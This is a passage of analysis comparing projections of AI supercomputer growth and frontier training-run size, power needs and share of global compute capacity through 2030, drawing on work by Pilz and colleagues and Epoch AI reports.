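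The largest sites have so far grown faster than this projection. Pilz and colleagues' trend gives 500,000 H100e for June 2026 and 1 million for June 2027, but Colossus 2 passed 1 million around July 2026. The trend reaches 3 million in June 2028, five months after Hyperion is due to have 3.7 million. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so they may have missed some large systems. Three of the four named authors worked at Epoch, but their projection starts from different data than the 2024 report and has held up well for its first year and a half.

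Larger sites don't automatically lead to larger runs, however. From 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned systems were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required. If developers kept that margin, a run of 2e29 FLOP would require a system with 160 million H100e. The run is possible by 2030 only if a developer uses a much larger share of its best hardware for one model than developers have in the past.

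Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* extrapolates the size of training runs to about 1e29 FLOP and estimates that a run of that size would need about 10 GW of power and a cluster costing about $200 billion. The 2024 report's power estimate was lower, at 6 GW, because it assumed a run of about seven months. By the 2024 report's method, a run of 1e29 FLOP lasting two months, the current length according to *AI in 2030*, would also need 10 GW.

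In this later report, Epoch said that runs drawing more than a few gigawatts might be logistically impossible by 2030, though it expected the largest runs to reach at least multiple gigawatts if demand stayed on trend. It also noted that a frontier run used about 2.5 percent of the world's installed AI computing capacity while it lasted, and concluded that runs could grow faster than total capacity.

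That room would disappear quickly. The report projects runs 1,000 times as large as those of 2025, while total capacity grows 2.3x a year, or about 64-fold in five years. If runs still lasted two months, the largest would then need 39 percent of the world's capacity. Spreading the work over six months would reduce this to 13 percent. If capacity instead kept growing 2.6x a year, as it did in the year to mid-2026, the six-month run would need about 7 percent.
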